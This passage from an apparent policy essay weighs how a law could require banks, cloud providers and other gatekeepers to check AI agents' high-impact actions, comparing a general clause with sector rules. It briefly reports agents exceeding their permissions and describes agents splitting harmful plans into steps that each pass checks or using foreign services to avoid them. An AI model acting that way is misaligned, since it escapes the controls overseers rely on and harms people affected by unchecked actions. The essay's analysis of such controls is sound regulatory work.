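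Rivera (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t regulate AI into submission*, prefers to leave such controls to businesses. He points to a June 2026 executive order that rejects mandatory government licensing or preclearance of AI models. The clause is compatible with that order because it requires no permission to build or release a model. Rivera also recommends human approval for large payments and major system changes. He cites a survey in which 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, which suggests that many businesses haven't managed this well on their own. The survey figure doesn't measure how much harm resulted, so it is better support for a rule limited to actions with large effects than for one that covers every action.

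Gatekeepers could also abuse their position. An online marketplace with its own shopping agent might refuse a rival's agent and call the refusal a security measure. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a draft bill that would require large platforms to admit other companies' agents on fair terms, though only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission. A platform that denied access for privacy or security reasons would have to publish its reasons in a report. The agent's provider would get about 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the commission. A checkpoint rule could borrow these protections. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner introduced a bill building on the draft in July, as S. 5051.

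Records would give a bank or cloud provider a different kind of power, because it could use them to study its customers' business. Erik P's receipts would contain hashes of a request's details instead of the details themselves. An investigator who obtained the original request from the customer could check whether it matched the receipt. This is a sensible compromise, although the gatekeeper would still see the request when it ran the check.

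Firms may also comply on paper only. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a doctor can meet every formal requirement and still prescribe a drug for an improper purpose, and that an agent could likewise break a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check. No clause can fully prevent this, but the law can make pretence harder by letting the regulator send forbidden requests without warning and fine gatekeepers that let them through. Such tests would quickly expose a check that had been switched off, but not a limit set so high that it never blocked anything.

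Finally, an agent can use a payment company or email service in a country without the rule. The law can still cover the domestic end of many actions. A domestic bank has to check a $40,000 transfer even if the money is going to a foreign wallet, and a government can require its contractors to use only services that run the check. But once the money is in that wallet, the agent can spend it without further checks. Foreign services can also send emails to domestic inboxes unless the receiving services block them. As with export controls, cooperation between countries would reduce the problem, but it could persist if even a few countries didn't cooperate.

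### One general rule or several?

One clause could apply to every sector, or each regulator could write its own. The evidence differs so much between sectors that a single list of release conditions would be very long or too vague to enforce.

| Sector | Possible gatekeeper | Evidence before release | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | The payer's bank | Current authority, matching account, delivery | Hold the payment |
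| Cloud services | The cloud provider | Recent backup, a second person's approval | Keep the data |
| Power and water | The network operator | Sensor readings, an engineer's approval | Make the equipment safe and keep monitoring it |
| Health | The prescribing system | Patient record, drug interactions, valid licence | Refer the case to a clinician |
| Employment | The employer | Evidence from outside the software | Keep the employee in the job |

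Separate rules for different fields can build on gatekeepers and regulators that already exist, and they can be narrow enough to pass. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026) describes California's law on firing as requiring a person to stand behind the decision. That law didn't have to cover payments or power stations.

Knowledge of the particular field is especially important when writing rules for halts. In a pilot study, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) found that rational agents produced the most volatile returns but not the most persistent market stress. A rule that paused trading whenever prices moved a lot could stop traders from adjusting usefully to new information. The paper recommends different tools for different behaviour, such as pauses in single stocks for herding and closer surveillance of unusual trading volumes for manipulation.

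But separate rules leave gaps between sectors. An agent can read a medical record, email it to a stranger and then pay a bill, and no sector regulator would be responsible for all three steps. Mass email might have no suitable regulator. Firms that work in several sectors would also have to keep several kinds of records and run several kinds of tests.

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) suggest a structure that could combine the two approaches, though they designed it only for finance. Firms would run standard controls beside each AI model and across the whole company, with interchangeable modules for different laws and countries. Regulators would run their own software to look for patterns across firms, such as an invoice split among five banks, which no bank could see alone. Independent auditors would check the results.

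The best arrangement is probably a short general law with sector rules under it. The general law can fix the requirements for independence, records, testing and certification (elements 4 and 8 to 10 of the clause), because these can be much the same in every sector. Sector regulators would set the thresholds, gatekeepers, release conditions, overrides and emergency exceptions, and decide what happens when a check fails. Payments and cloud deletions are good places to start because each has an obvious gatekeeper and an effect that software can measure. For mass email, the legislature would have to appoint a regulator first.
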